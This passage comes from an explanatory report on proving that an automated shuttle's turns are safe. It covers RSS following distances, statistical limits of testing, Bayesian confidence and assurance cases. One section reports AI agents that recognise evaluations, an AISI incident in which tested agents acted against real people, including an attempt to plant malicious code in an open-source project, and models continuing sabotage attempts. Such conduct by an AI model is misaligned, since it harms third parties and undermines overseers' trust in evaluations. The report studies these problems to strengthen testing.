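or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time and a is the highest acceleration during it. The rear car brakes at b_min or more, and the front car at b_max or less. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before braking, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car needs to stop.

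Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, which accompanies its RSS software, suggests a response time of 1 second for the automated car, acceleration of 3.5 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. The table applies these values to the shuttle when it follows a car and both move at 14 m/s.

| Assumption | Safe following distance |
|---|---|
| Intel's suggested values | 42 m |
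| Car in front brakes at 12 m/s² | 46 m |
| Shuttle takes 2 seconds to respond | 78 m |
| Shuttle brakes at only 2 m/s² | 80 m |
| Shuttle does not accelerate while responding | 26 m |

Intel acknowledges that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s², so some cars already exceed the 8 m/s² it assumes. It presents all the values as open to discussion. German drivers commonly leave about 25 m at this speed. Intel suggests that developers might assume a car will not accelerate past the speed limit, which would bring the calculated distance much closer to normal practice.

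Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car that responds correctly whenever the distance becomes unsafe will never hit the car in front, provided that the front car does not reverse or brake harder than assumed. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) calls this kind of result "conditional safety", meaning that the response avoids a collision if it begins in a state that satisfies the stated condition. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a formal proof in the theorem prover KeYmaera X that cars following the RSS rules for motion along the road do not collide.

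A safety limit set by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is safe only if its premises hold. Koopman and colleagues describe cases where they can fail, such as when the car in front hits a boulder that has just fallen on the road or the rear car's brakes get wet in a puddle. The software can check the reasoning from these premises very thoroughly, but it cannot establish that the brakes are dry. Assumptions about a learned function can fail in equally specific ways, but the RSS premises are few and explicit.

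Koopman and colleagues found that the original safe-distance formula compares only where the two cars stop, so it can give too short a distance when they would collide while both are still braking. Suppose a car at 20 m/s is behind one at 10 m/s, and both brake at once, the rear car at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 2 m/s². Each needs 25 m to stop, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the rear car is initially travelling twice as fast, and it would hit the front car before either stopped unless it started more than 8 m behind. The original proof assumed that the front car could brake harder than the rear one. Koopman and colleagues added a formula for the cases this left out.

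They also found that the safe distance between two cars at 25 m/s ranged from 1.4 m to 727 m in their examples, depending on road conditions and braking ability. Using the largest value everywhere would make the car useless, so they divide the operational design domain into small regions, such as flat dry roads or icy hills, and apply worst-case reasoning within each. Probability is then needed only to decide which region the car is in.

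This makes the proofs more useful, but the choice of region has to be extremely reliable. Suppose the shuttle's software selects a "nobody speeds" region and requires a gap of only 94 m, when 2% of drivers speed. The risk at that gap is about 1.8%. If the software made this mistake on more than one turn in 18,000, the mistake alone would push the failure rate above the target.

At junctions, RSS lets a car without right of way pull out if the driver with priority can stop in time, but the failure target in the shuttle illustration counts a turn as unsafe if it relies on the other driver to brake. With Intel's values for human drivers, including a 2-second response time, an oncoming driver at 14 m/s needs about 90 m to stop, or 53 m if the driver does not accelerate first. The second figure is less than the 70 m the shuttle requires because RSS lets the shuttle rely on that braking.

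Hidden vehicles raise a similar problem. RSS lets the shuttle assume a maximum speed for a motorcycle behind a van, and treats anything faster as unreasonable. If a motorcycle arrives at twice that speed, the shuttle may not be responsible for the crash, but the rider is still injured. RSS is therefore a useful standard of careful driving, but complying with it does not establish how often the shuttle will fail. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters, which seems right because the trade-off between caution and traffic flow affects everyone on the road.

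### Which missing information matters

The risk threshold required the shuttle to wait at 85 m but did not specify which additional information would let it go. *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* (Rakow, 2022) analyses when a system that acts on its beliefs can still reach its goals. In this analysis, a belief is a set of possible worlds without probabilities, and each world includes a past, a present and possible futures.

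Rakow's main example is also a left turn across an oncoming car. The turning car must avoid a collision and, if possible, complete the turn. A fast oncoming car clears the junction in time, but a slow one will be in the way. The turning car cannot measure the other car's speed or position, but fast cars are red and slow ones are blue. The turning car's sensor swaps these colours at a distance and detects them correctly close up.

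The initial belief is therefore false but harmless, because the turning car has to move forward first in either case, and the sensor is reporting the right colour by the time the car must choose. If the sensor always swapped the colours, the car would turn when it should not. An engineer could fix this by programming the car to act contrary to its belief, but Rakow would call the result automatic, not autonomous, because the action no longer follows from the belief.

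A different problem arises when the car's position is uncertain. If the car should turn now at one possible position but drive straight on at another, no single action is best for both.

Rakow proved that an algorithm can determine whether, in a finite model of the world, some way of forming beliefs would let the system choose its own actions and do as well as any strategy based on the same observations. If so, the algorithm can also construct that way of forming beliefs. The computation may be enormous, and Rakow intends the method for simple models early in design, when engineers are still choosing sensors.

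Rakow (2023) used the same approach in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* to define which information is relevant. Roughly, a set of observations, built-in knowledge and possible beliefs is relevant if the system can succeed with it and would do worse if any part were missing. There may be several such sets, because knowledge can replace observations. For example, a car can calculate its average acceleration from its speed and the time. A car whose position sensor fails only in rain can use position and time instead if it knows it will not rain.

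Halving the standard deviation of the shuttle's distance sensor to 2.5 m would almost eliminate the 0.1% risk at 85 m if nobody speeds. If 2% of drivers speed, however, the risk would still be about 2%, because the shuttle cannot tell from distance alone which drivers are speeding. It would also need to know the car's speed. Alternatively, the city could build speed humps that kept everyone below 14 m/s. The shuttle could then use the 94 m limit without measuring speed, as long as the humps remained effective.

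Rakow's method cannot replace the risk calculation, because it treats the rest of the world as an opponent and requires success whatever that opponent does. If the model allowed any speeding cars, the method would rule out the turn at 85 m, however rare those cars were. The result also applies only to the designers' model of the world, and Rakow leaves the differences between that model and real traffic to later stages of design.

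When no action suits every possible world, Rakow (2023) suggests adding sensors or knowledge, or weakening the goals so that an uncertain system chooses the safe option. For the shuttle, this would usually mean waiting.

### When waiting adds risk

Waiting is not always safe, and a strict limit can require a lot of it. If oncoming cars arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second, and the shuttle needs a gap of T seconds, its average wait is

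(e^(λT) − 1 − λT) / λ.

Suppose a car arrives every 4 seconds on average, travelling at 14 m/s. If the shuttle needs a gap of only 5 seconds, the time the turn takes, it waits about 5 seconds on average. The average wait rises to about 11 seconds with the 94 m limit and about 22 seconds with the 120 m limit. Drivers stuck behind the shuttle might lose patience and overtake it at the junction. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also warn that overly defensive driving confuses people and blocks traffic.

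A threshold that applies only to turning does not account for these risks. Suppose a turn has a two in a million chance of being unsafe, while waiting for the next gap has a 10 in a million chance of causing an equally serious incident behind the shuttle. The threshold rules out the turn, although waiting is five times as dangerous. The software should estimate the risk of every available action, including waiting, and choose the one with the lowest risk if none meets the limit.

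Stopping can be more dangerous still once the turn has begun. Cruise told NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that its car in the 2022 San Francisco crash had stopped during the turn partly to leave the other vehicle a path. The other vehicle hit it. The shuttle can usually wait before it enters the oncoming lane. After that, its software has to compare the risk of stopping with the risk of finishing the turn, and always stopping when uncertain could leave the shuttle in the most dangerous place.

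Driving slowly has a similar drawback. Koopman and colleagues suggest that developers could initially keep a vehicle below 20 km/h in many situations, so that it could stop quickly and would be less likely to kill a pedestrian. But if a lower speed made the shuttle's turn take 7 seconds, an oncoming car travelling at 14 m/s would have to be at least 98 m away when the turn began, even with perfect measurements. The operator might do better to send the shuttle through a junction where a traffic light stops the oncoming cars.

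## What testing and operating experience can show

Developers can test the shuttle by counting how many of its turns are unsafe, even if they don't understand how the learned function decides when to turn. The test needs many turns, and they have to resemble those the shuttle will make in service.

### The number of failure-free turns

Suppose each turn is unsafe with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n turns in a row are all safe is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with confidence c that the rate is no higher than p, the developers need a run so long that a shuttle failing at rate p would complete it with probability 1 − c at most. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − c gives

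n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p).

For the target of one unsafe turn in a million and 95% confidence, n is about 3 million turns. A single shuttle that makes five turns an hour for 12 hours a day would need 137 years to complete that many, and a hundred identical shuttles would need about 500 days.

This test is hard to pass, even for a shuttle that meets its target. A shuttle that averages exactly one unsafe turn per million has only a 5% chance of making 3 million turns without one. A shuttle with a tenth of that rate has a 74% chance. The developers can allow one unsafe turn, but they then need about 4.7 million turns. They have to decide this before the test, because allowing a failure after it happens would give a bad shuttle a second chance to pass.

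A stronger claim also requires many more failure-free turns. As described earlier, the developers had to aim for one unsafe turn in ten million, with about 99.91% confidence, to allow for doubt. By the same formula, that takes 70 million failure-free turns, or 32 years for the hundred shuttles.

### Three classic results

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a 10-hour mission. Even testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. They also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the fall in failure rate as programmers remove bugs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers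 would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics to reach a similar conclusion, that past experience can support a forecast about as long as the experience itself. If observers start with no view about the failure rate, then after n failure-free turns they should put the chance that the next n will also be failure-free at only about 50%.

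Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the classical formula to road deaths. American drivers had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, so automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal event to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) compares several methods with this study and gives Waymo's total at the time as just over 20 million autonomous miles on public roads.

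Testing is still useful for some targets. No realistic number of aircraft would be enough to demonstrate Butler and Finelli's target, but driving 275 million miles mainly requires a large fleet and enough time. The shuttle's target is easier still. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that developers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, and a developer who only follows the standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

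Butler and Finelli found an exception of their own, for systems that receive inputs rarely in use but can be tested quickly. If each test takes 0.1 seconds and the system receives ten inputs a second, showing that it meets their target takes over a million years. At one input a day, it takes 1.3 years. The shuttle seems to fit this exception because it turns only once every 12 minutes. At 0.1 seconds each, a computer could replay 3 million recorded turns in three and a half days. But somebody would first have to record those turns, or build a simulator whose drivers behave like real ones. Butler and Finelli point out that testers must also establish whether each answer was correct, which can take longer than running the test.

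### From a network's error rate to the system's

Developers of learned functions usually measure errors per image or per decision, which differs from the rate of unsafe turns. Suppose the shuttle assesses ten gaps that are too short before each turn it makes. If it wrongly accepts one short gap in 100,000, about one turn in 10,000 is unsafe. To meet its target, it may wrongly accept only one short gap in ten million. Overall accuracy is an even poorer guide, because it also counts as errors the adequate gaps that the shuttle refuses.

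Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works in the other direction, from a safety objective to a requirement on the network. The example is a system that warns pilots when their taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. It may fail to confirm a sign in no more than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. A network examines 12 images during each approach, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability m, independently of the others, then

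P(sign not confirmed) = Σ C(12, i) mⁱ (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The system just meets the objective when m is about 12.4%, so Pai requires no more than 10%. At that rate the system would miss only one sign in 20,000.

The images are not independent, however, because consecutive ones show almost the same scene. Suppose glare hides the sign during one approach in ten, and the network misses it in all 12 images from that approach but never otherwise. The network still misses 10% of images, but the system now misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the objective. Pai acknowledges the dependence but says that the independence assumption serves only to set the requirements, and that developers must verify the system on realistic sequences. This is reasonable, but the 10% figure then contributes little to the safety argument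 by itself. To support the objective directly with 95% confidence, testers would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign.

### What generalisation bounds add

A generalisation bound limits how far a learned function's true error rate is likely to be from the rate measured on a sample. A common one uses Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent samples and a margin h, its one-sided form is

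P(true error − measured error > h) ≤ e^(−2nh²).

With 3 million samples and a 5% chance that the bound is wrong, h is about 7 in 10,000. Even if the shuttle's function made no errors in the sample, the bound would allow a true error rate 700 times the target. The earlier formula gave a bound of one in a million from the same data.

The results differ so much because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every error rate, including 50%, where chance variation is greatest. The earlier formula applies only to runs without a failure, which a function with a high error rate would almost never complete. With Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of one in a million would require 1.5 trillion samples.

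The bound is more useful when the requirement is looser. Pai uses a two-sided version, with a margin of 1.2 percentage points and a 0.1% chance of exceeding it, and finds that 26,393 independent images are enough. Halving the margin would quadruple that number. Pai notes that other methods may need fewer samples if their assumptions hold.

The figure also applies only to a network that developers chose before they looked at the data. If they try many networks and keep the one that scores best, its score will partly reflect luck. The simplest correction multiplies the probability on the right by the number of networks they could have chosen. For 1,000 networks tested on the same 3 million samples, the margin rises to about 13 in 10,000. If the error is measured on the training data instead, the correction has to cover every network that training could have produced. A network with a million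 32-bit weights has so many possible settings that the margin is 1.9, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 1. More refined bounds exist, but a separate test set avoids most of the problem. None of these bounds accounts for differences between the test data and the conditions of use.

### Starting from the worst reasonable belief

The 95% in the classical formula means, as Zhao and colleagues explain, that a shuttle with a rate above the target would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that a shuttle that passed meets the target. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 designs never turn unsafely, and the other 9,900 fail slightly more often than the target allows. All 100 safe designs would pass a test of 3 million turns, but so would about 495 of the others, so a design that passes has only about a 17% chance of meeting the target.

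A Bayesian calculation gives the probability that people want, but it needs a prior distribution, which states how likely every possible failure rate was before the test. Few assessors could justify such a detailed belief. When a test produces few or no failures, the answer can depend heavily on details of the prior that the assessors made up.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only beliefs that evidence supports. Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than g, an engineering goal stricter than the target p. Many priors fit this belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence, after the test, that the failure rate meets the target.

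Zhao and colleagues proved that this worst prior puts all its probability on just two failure rates. After a failure-free test, one of them is g, with probability θ, and the other is just above p, with probability 1 − θ. A good shuttle is then as bad as the assessor's belief allows, and a bad one is only barely bad, so the test has the most trouble telling them apart. Updating this prior with n failure-free turns gives

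confidence in the target ≥ θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The table applies this to the shuttle, with a goal of one unsafe turn in 100 million.

| Confidence in the goal before testing | Failure-free turns needed for 95% confidence in the target |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 million |
| 50% | 3.0 million |
| 90% | 0.75 million |

For automated cars, Zhao and colleagues set a goal of being a hundred times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars meet this goal needs 69 million fatality-free miles to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers, compared with 275 million by the classical method. An assessor who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

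The reduction in testing comes entirely from the 90% confidence, so that figure needs good evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems that can stop the vehicle without machine learning, and on how often similarly verified systems have turned out to be sound. That could work for a well-designed guard, but 90% confidence in the shuttle's network seems much harder to justify. The method also never supports a claim stricter than the goal, however long the test, because the assessor expressed no belief about rates below it.

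Failures greatly increase the amount of driving this method requires. Suppose the assessor who has 90% confidence also believes that no shuttle could be safer than one unsafe turn in a trillion. A single unsafe turn then raises the requirement from 0.75 million turns to about 14.6 million. Under the worst prior, a good shuttle would now almost never fail, so the failure is strong evidence that this one is bad. In another example, Zhao and colleagues considered a claim that cars are 20% safer than human drivers and assumed 43 fatalities. Their method required 79 billion miles, about 16 times as many as the classical method.

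### When the tests are not independent

These calculations treat each turn as an independent trial. Suppose instead that the shuttle makes its test turns in batches of 100, that the weather and the lorry parked at the corner stay the same within each batch, and that all the turns in a batch succeed or fail together. The 3 million turns then count as only 30,000 independent trials, and support a claim of one unsafe turn in 10,000.

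Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended conservative Bayesian inference to tests whose results may be correlated. Their model has a second unknown, the probability that a test fails when the previous one failed. If this probability is higher than the ordinary failure rate, failures cluster. Before testing, the assessor states how likely such clustering is.

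In one example, an assessor is 75% confident that a system fails on no more than one demand in 100,000, and wants to claim that it fails on no more than one in 10,000. If the tests are independent, each success raises confidence in the claim. If the assessor has any belief that test results cluster, confidence rises at first but eventually falls as failure-free tests accumulate, because a very long run without failures could mean that the test cases were all easy or that the testers were failing to notice errors.

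The effect is less severe for a system simple enough that it may contain no faults. Confidence then keeps rising towards a limit, which is about 93% given 70% prior confidence that there are no faults and a 5% belief in clustering. For systems that do have faults, a few failures can eventually lead to more confidence than no failures would, because they show that the tests can produce different outcomes. Each failure still increases the testing required.

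The fall in confidence comes from an assessor who assumes the worst case and never investigates whether the tests are too easy, so it is not a reason for developers to stop testing while their results are good. The shuttle's developers can investigate by spreading the turns over different seasons, times of day and traffic conditions, and by including cases they expect to be hard.

### What the records leave out

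Even a long test can mislead if the records lack detail. Salako and Muhammad (August 2026) examined this problem in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, for a guard that allows or blocks each manoeuvre an automated vehicle plans. The guard can fail by blocking a safe manoeuvre or by allowing a dangerous one. Some logs record which kind of failure occurred, and others record only that the guard failed.

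The study compared assessors who use the two kinds of log. Each assessor starts out 90% confident that the guard errs on no more than about one decision in 9 billion, and wants to be 95% confident that its error rate is within a looser limit. As long as no failure occurs, they all need the same number of decisions to reach that confidence.

Suppose the guard fails once after making about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows the type of failure then needs roughly 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, about a thousand times as many as an assessor who does not know the type. The first assessor must also have grounds to believe that neither type of failure is practically impossible, because without them no number of further successes is enough.

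Knowing the type of each failure, and not just the number of failures, can make an assessor much less confident in a guard, because an accurate guard might make errors of only one type. For example, if an accurate guard might never block a safe manoeuvre, then a single needless block is strong evidence that the guard being assessed is not accurate. An assessor who knows only that one failure occurred cannot make this inference, and so reaches an optimistic conclusion even with a method designed to be conservative. Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest.

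The study uses illustrative targets and no vehicle data, so its figures in the trillions indicate only the direction of the error and can't be used to decide how long to test. It also adds the two error rates together, which counts a needless wait the same as a missed motorcycle. The missing detail is a more direct problem for the shuttle, because a log that only counts the guard's failures doesn't record how many of them led to unsafe turns.

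Recording the type can be difficult. If the guard brakes and no accident follows, analysts can't tell from that outcome alone whether braking was necessary. They have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and Salako and Muhammad leave out the uncertainty in those reconstructions.

### New conditions and new software

Salako and Muhammad's results apply only while the software and the operating conditions stay much the same. Suppose the shuttle makes its 3 million test turns in daylight, but 10% of its turns in service are after dark. If one turn in 10,000 is unsafe in the dark, the overall rate is at least one in 100,000, which is ten times the target, and the daylight tests would not reveal it.

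Software updates cause the same problem. If the hundred shuttles get a new version every 90 days and the developers restart the count each time, each version makes only 540,000 turns. Even with no failures, that supports a claim no stronger than one unsafe turn in about 180,000.

Developers would like to carry over some of the old evidence. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much can carry over, given an assessor's stated confidence that the new version or new city is no worse than the old one. In their example, the cars have already driven the 69 million fatality-free miles needed for the original claim. The last column applies their formula to a shuttle that has made the 0.75 million turns required with 90% prior confidence.

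| Confidence that the new version or city is no worse | Further fatality-free miles for the cars | Further failure-free turns for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | none |
| 99% | 19 million | 0.2 million |
| 80% | 170 million | 1.9 million |

At 80%, the new version needs more evidence than the old one did. The assessor was 90% confident that the old version met its engineering goal before it drove, but has only a comparison to support the new one. An assessor with separate grounds for confidence in the new version could use them to reduce the evidence needed. But choosing whichever calculation gives the smaller number would defeat the purpose of being conservative.

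The table also shows why regression tests, which check whether an update has made anything worse, are valuable. Raising confidence from 80% to 99% saves the shuttle about 1.7 million turns, but the developers would need convincing evidence to justify 99%, since retraining can improve a network's average performance while making it worse at handling rare situations.

Another approach is to extrapolate from improvement across versions. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo data on disengagements, the occasions when a human driver takes over. They found the forecasts potentially useful for planning tests, but warned against treating disengagements as a measure of safety. As the software improves, drivers may trust it more and fail to take over when they should.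 A company that wants to reduce disengagements could also do so without making its cars safer.

### Agents that recognise a test

A language model that plans actions might be able to detect that it is being tested, which the shuttle's network cannot do. Suppose such an agent completes 3,000 test tasks without a harmful action. The classical formula gives an upper bound of one in 1,000 on its rate of harmful actions, but only if it behaves in use as it does in tests. If it can recognise the tests, the result may not be evidence of how it behaves on other tasks, and a longer test of the same kind would not help.

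In July 2026, agents that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing on cybersecurity tasks acted against real people and organisations. AISI tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). The technical paper, as quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, describes 19 instances of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts. In the most serious instance, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. AISI knew of no resulting harm and was uncertain how far the model had recognised that its targets were real.

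AISI later examined why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). If the model thought the real people were part of a fictional exercise, its behaviour in the test is weak evidence of how it would act when it knows that the consequences are real. The result is much more worrying if the model recognised that the people were real.

Good results are ambiguous too. In April 2026, AISI reported tests of whether models would continue attempts at sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview actively did so 7% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. AISI advised caution in interpreting these results, partly because models increasingly recognise evaluations. Counting attempts cannot show whether a model that never continues sabotage in a test is well behaved or has recognised the test.

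An agent can also mistake real use for a test. Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. An agent that is careful only when it believes the consequences are real would be dangerous in that situation.

Testers can try to make tests look like ordinary use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes test runs that models could not reliably distinguish from real deployment data. This is probably the most direct remedy, but testers have to check whether each new model can tell the difference, because a more capable one may notice differences that earlier models missed.

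## How an assurance argument combines evidence and doubt

The shuttle's developers might finish testing with a record of 3 million safe turns, a digital fingerprint of the software and a year of traffic counts. They would still have to explain why this evidence, taken together, justifies confidence that the shuttle meets its failure target. They can do this in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, with its evidence and assumptions, that a system has a stated property. Engineers usually call an assurance case for safety a safety case.

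The practice began in Britain, according to *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. In the 1970s, a committee on workplace safety observed that detailed rules encouraged people to comply without thinking, and that many were out of date soon after they took effect. Operators in several industries now have to assess their own risks and argue that their controls are adequate, and an assessor has to decide whether the argument is good enough.

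### From the top claim to the evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common structure with three parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test log, establishes trustworthy facts. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Developers break a large claim into subclaims until each is small enough for evidence to support directly.

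In the shuttle example, the top claim is that at most one turn in a million on its route is unsafe. A small case based on testing might have four subclaims.

| Subclaim | Evidence | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The testers could recognise an unsafe turn | Calibration records for the roadside camera | The camera's clock ran slow |
| The shuttle made 3 million test turns and none was unsafe | The test log | Testers deleted some turns as "sensor faults" |
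| The test turns resemble those in service | Comparison of traffic, weather and time of day | Few test turns took place after dark |
| The software in service is the software tested | Digital fingerprint of the files | Engineers have since updated the perception software |

Even if all four subclaims are true, the top claim could be false, because a shuttle slightly worse than the target has about a 5% chance of completing 3 million safe turns. The developers can include this statistical uncertainty in the claim itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby call internal assessment. The 5% covers only the risk that the test result is misleading by chance. External assessment is people's confidence that the whole argument is right, including the part about the camera's clock.

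Lee and colleagues argue that classical safety cases suit modern AI poorly because it lacks precise specifications and because developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training. There may also be no right answer to score the model against, so developers often argue only that it is no worse than an existing system.

The shuttle's developers avoid much of this because they can use a roadside camera to check whether a gap was long enough. If they used a language model hosted by a supplier, however, an update could suddenly make the fourth subclaim false.

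### How Assurance 2.0 tightens the argument

Assessing a case under Assurance 2.0 involves three perspectives: the positive argument, the objections to it, and the doubts that remain (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024, *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*).

Each step in the positive argument should be deductive, which means that the claim must be true if its subclaims are. In many assurance cases, the subclaims only strongly suggest the claim. To make such a step deductive, developers add a side claim that states what else has to be true. For the shuttle, the side claim might be that nothing outside the four subclaims could make the test misleading.

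Somebody must support the side claim with evidence, so moving the doubt into it still leaves the doubt to be resolved. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this work to a hazard analysis. They recommend that engineers develop a general theory of sound testing, have it reviewed separately, and reuse it in other cases. Early in development, an unsupported side claim reading "something missing here" can mark an unresolved gap.

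The evidence also has to distinguish the claim from its opposite. Bloomfield and Rushby describe several confirmation measures for this, including one from Kemeny and Oppenheim:

[P(E | C) − P(E | not C)] / [P(E | C) + P(E | not C)].

Here P(E | C) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(E | not C) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The score is close to 1 for strong supporting evidence, zero for evidence that is equally likely either way, and negative for evidence against the claim.

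Suppose the shuttle's true rate of unsafe turns is either one in a million or one in 10,000. A thousand safe turns then give a score of only 0.05 in favour of the lower rate, while 3 million give a score of almost exactly 1. If the higher rate is instead two in a million, 3 million safe turns give a score of about 0.9. The score therefore depends on what the developers think the rate would be if their claim were false.

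In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers have checked their means of judging test results on the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed since then, success on the old version doesn't show how well the engineers can judge the new requirements, so the score is zero even though the check seems like strong evidence. A check of the shuttle's roadside camera from before the city repainted the lanes could have the same weakness. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough ratings of low, medium and high to calculated scores, since asking whether the requirements have changed is more useful than calculating a number.

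### Looking for defeaters

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the opposite of a claim, from undercutting defeaters, which are only reasons to doubt it. A video of an oncoming car braking hard for the shuttle would rebut the claim that no test turn was unsafe. A slow camera clock would only undercut the claim, because the turns may still have been safe.

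Until the developers resolve a defeater, they have to treat the affected claim and every claim above it as unsupported. The slow clock alone would therefore leave the shuttle's case incomplete. The developers could resolve this defeater by showing that the clock was accurate after all, or by correcting the measurements and revising the case.

Developers are badly placed to find such problems because they usually want the system approved. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) compare developers to defence lawyers, whose bias does little harm if a prosecutor argues the other side. They recommend challengers from inside the organisation and then from outside it. They cite a missile defence system in which external reviewers discovered a risk of inadvertent launch. Someone involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong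 wish to confirm that the system was safe. The opposing biases are unlikely to cancel exactly, though, since developers know the system better and may control what the challengers see.

Software can help with part of the search. Murugesan and colleagues describe a case for trusting a student to drive a teenager to a football game. One subclaim is that the student has never had an accident, but a testimonial mentions a minor one that was never officially recorded. The case also omits the condition of the car. Their tool records each statement as an object, a property and an environment, and translates the case into logical rules that a program can check for contradictions and gaps. The tool could detect the contradiction about the accident if someone had encoded both statements, but it would presumably not detect the omission of the car's condition unless a rule required the case to cover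 it. They demonstrate the tool on ArduCopter, an open-source drone system.

A long list of resolved defeaters is not necessarily reassuring. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which presumably include objections so weak that answering them only makes a case look well tested. The paper proposes that developers record why they included each defeater, what they assumed when judging it, and how much it could damage the argument. This record matters most when developers dismiss a defeater, because a reviewer can then check their reason.

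Some doubts will remain. Developers have to show that the risk from each is low enough to accept, and also consider how many there are. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten unresolved warnings from a program that checks code might be acceptable, but not 100. The shuttle's strict target allows fewer unresolved doubts. If reviewers can't agree whether one oncoming driver braked for the shuttle or for a pedestrian, that turn could decide whether the 3 million turns count as failure-free.

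### Calculating confidence in the top claim

Assessors who want an overall number usually estimate their confidence in the lowest claims and work up to the top claim. The result depends heavily on how they think the claims are related. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 method uses different formulas for different kinds of argument step. The table applies several of these formulas to three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

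| How the subclaims support the claim | Calculation | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The claim needs all three, and nobody knows how they are related | Subtract the total doubt from 1 | 55% |
| The claim needs all three, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before | Multiply conditional confidences of 90%, 89% and 95% | 76% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important share of the concerns | Take the average | 85% |
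| All address the same concerns and overlap completely | Take the highest | 90% |
| All address the same concerns independently | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The doubt in the top claim ranges from 0.3% to 45% depending on the formula, although the confidences in the subclaims barely change. Choosing the wrong formula can therefore cause a much larger error than misjudging a subclaim by a few percentage points.

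A weighted average of confidence in the subclaims can overstate confidence in the overall claim. Suppose the developers are 99% confident that the shuttle turns safely in front of cars, 99% for buses and 70% for motorcycles. If 80% of oncoming vehicles are cars, 10% buses and 10% motorcycles, the weighted average is about 96%. This is the probability that the relevant subclaim is true for one oncoming vehicle chosen at random. The claim that the shuttle is safe with all three types can be at most 70% probable, because it requires the motorcycle subclaim to be true.

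**Bayesian networks** represent dependencies directly. Assessors draw an arrow from each variable to those it influences and specify how likely each outcome is for every combination of influences. Software then updates all the probabilities when evidence arrives.

Suppose the assessors start out 80% confident that the shuttle meets its target and 90% confident that the roadside camera is accurate. A shuttle that meets the target always passes the test, in this simplified example. One that doesn't has a 5% chance of passing if the camera is accurate, and always passes if the camera is faulty. After a pass, confidence that the shuttle meets its target is

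0.8 / [0.8 + 0.2 × (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1)] ≈ 96.5%.

A longer test could reduce to almost zero the 5% chance that a bad shuttle passes when the camera works. Confidence in the shuttle would still not exceed 97.6%, because a faulty camera would pass a bad shuttle however many turns it made. In the network, a pass also raises the probability that the camera is faulty from 10% to about 12%. In Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier example of an unreliable test standard, a system that failed the test still had a 59% chance of being correct.

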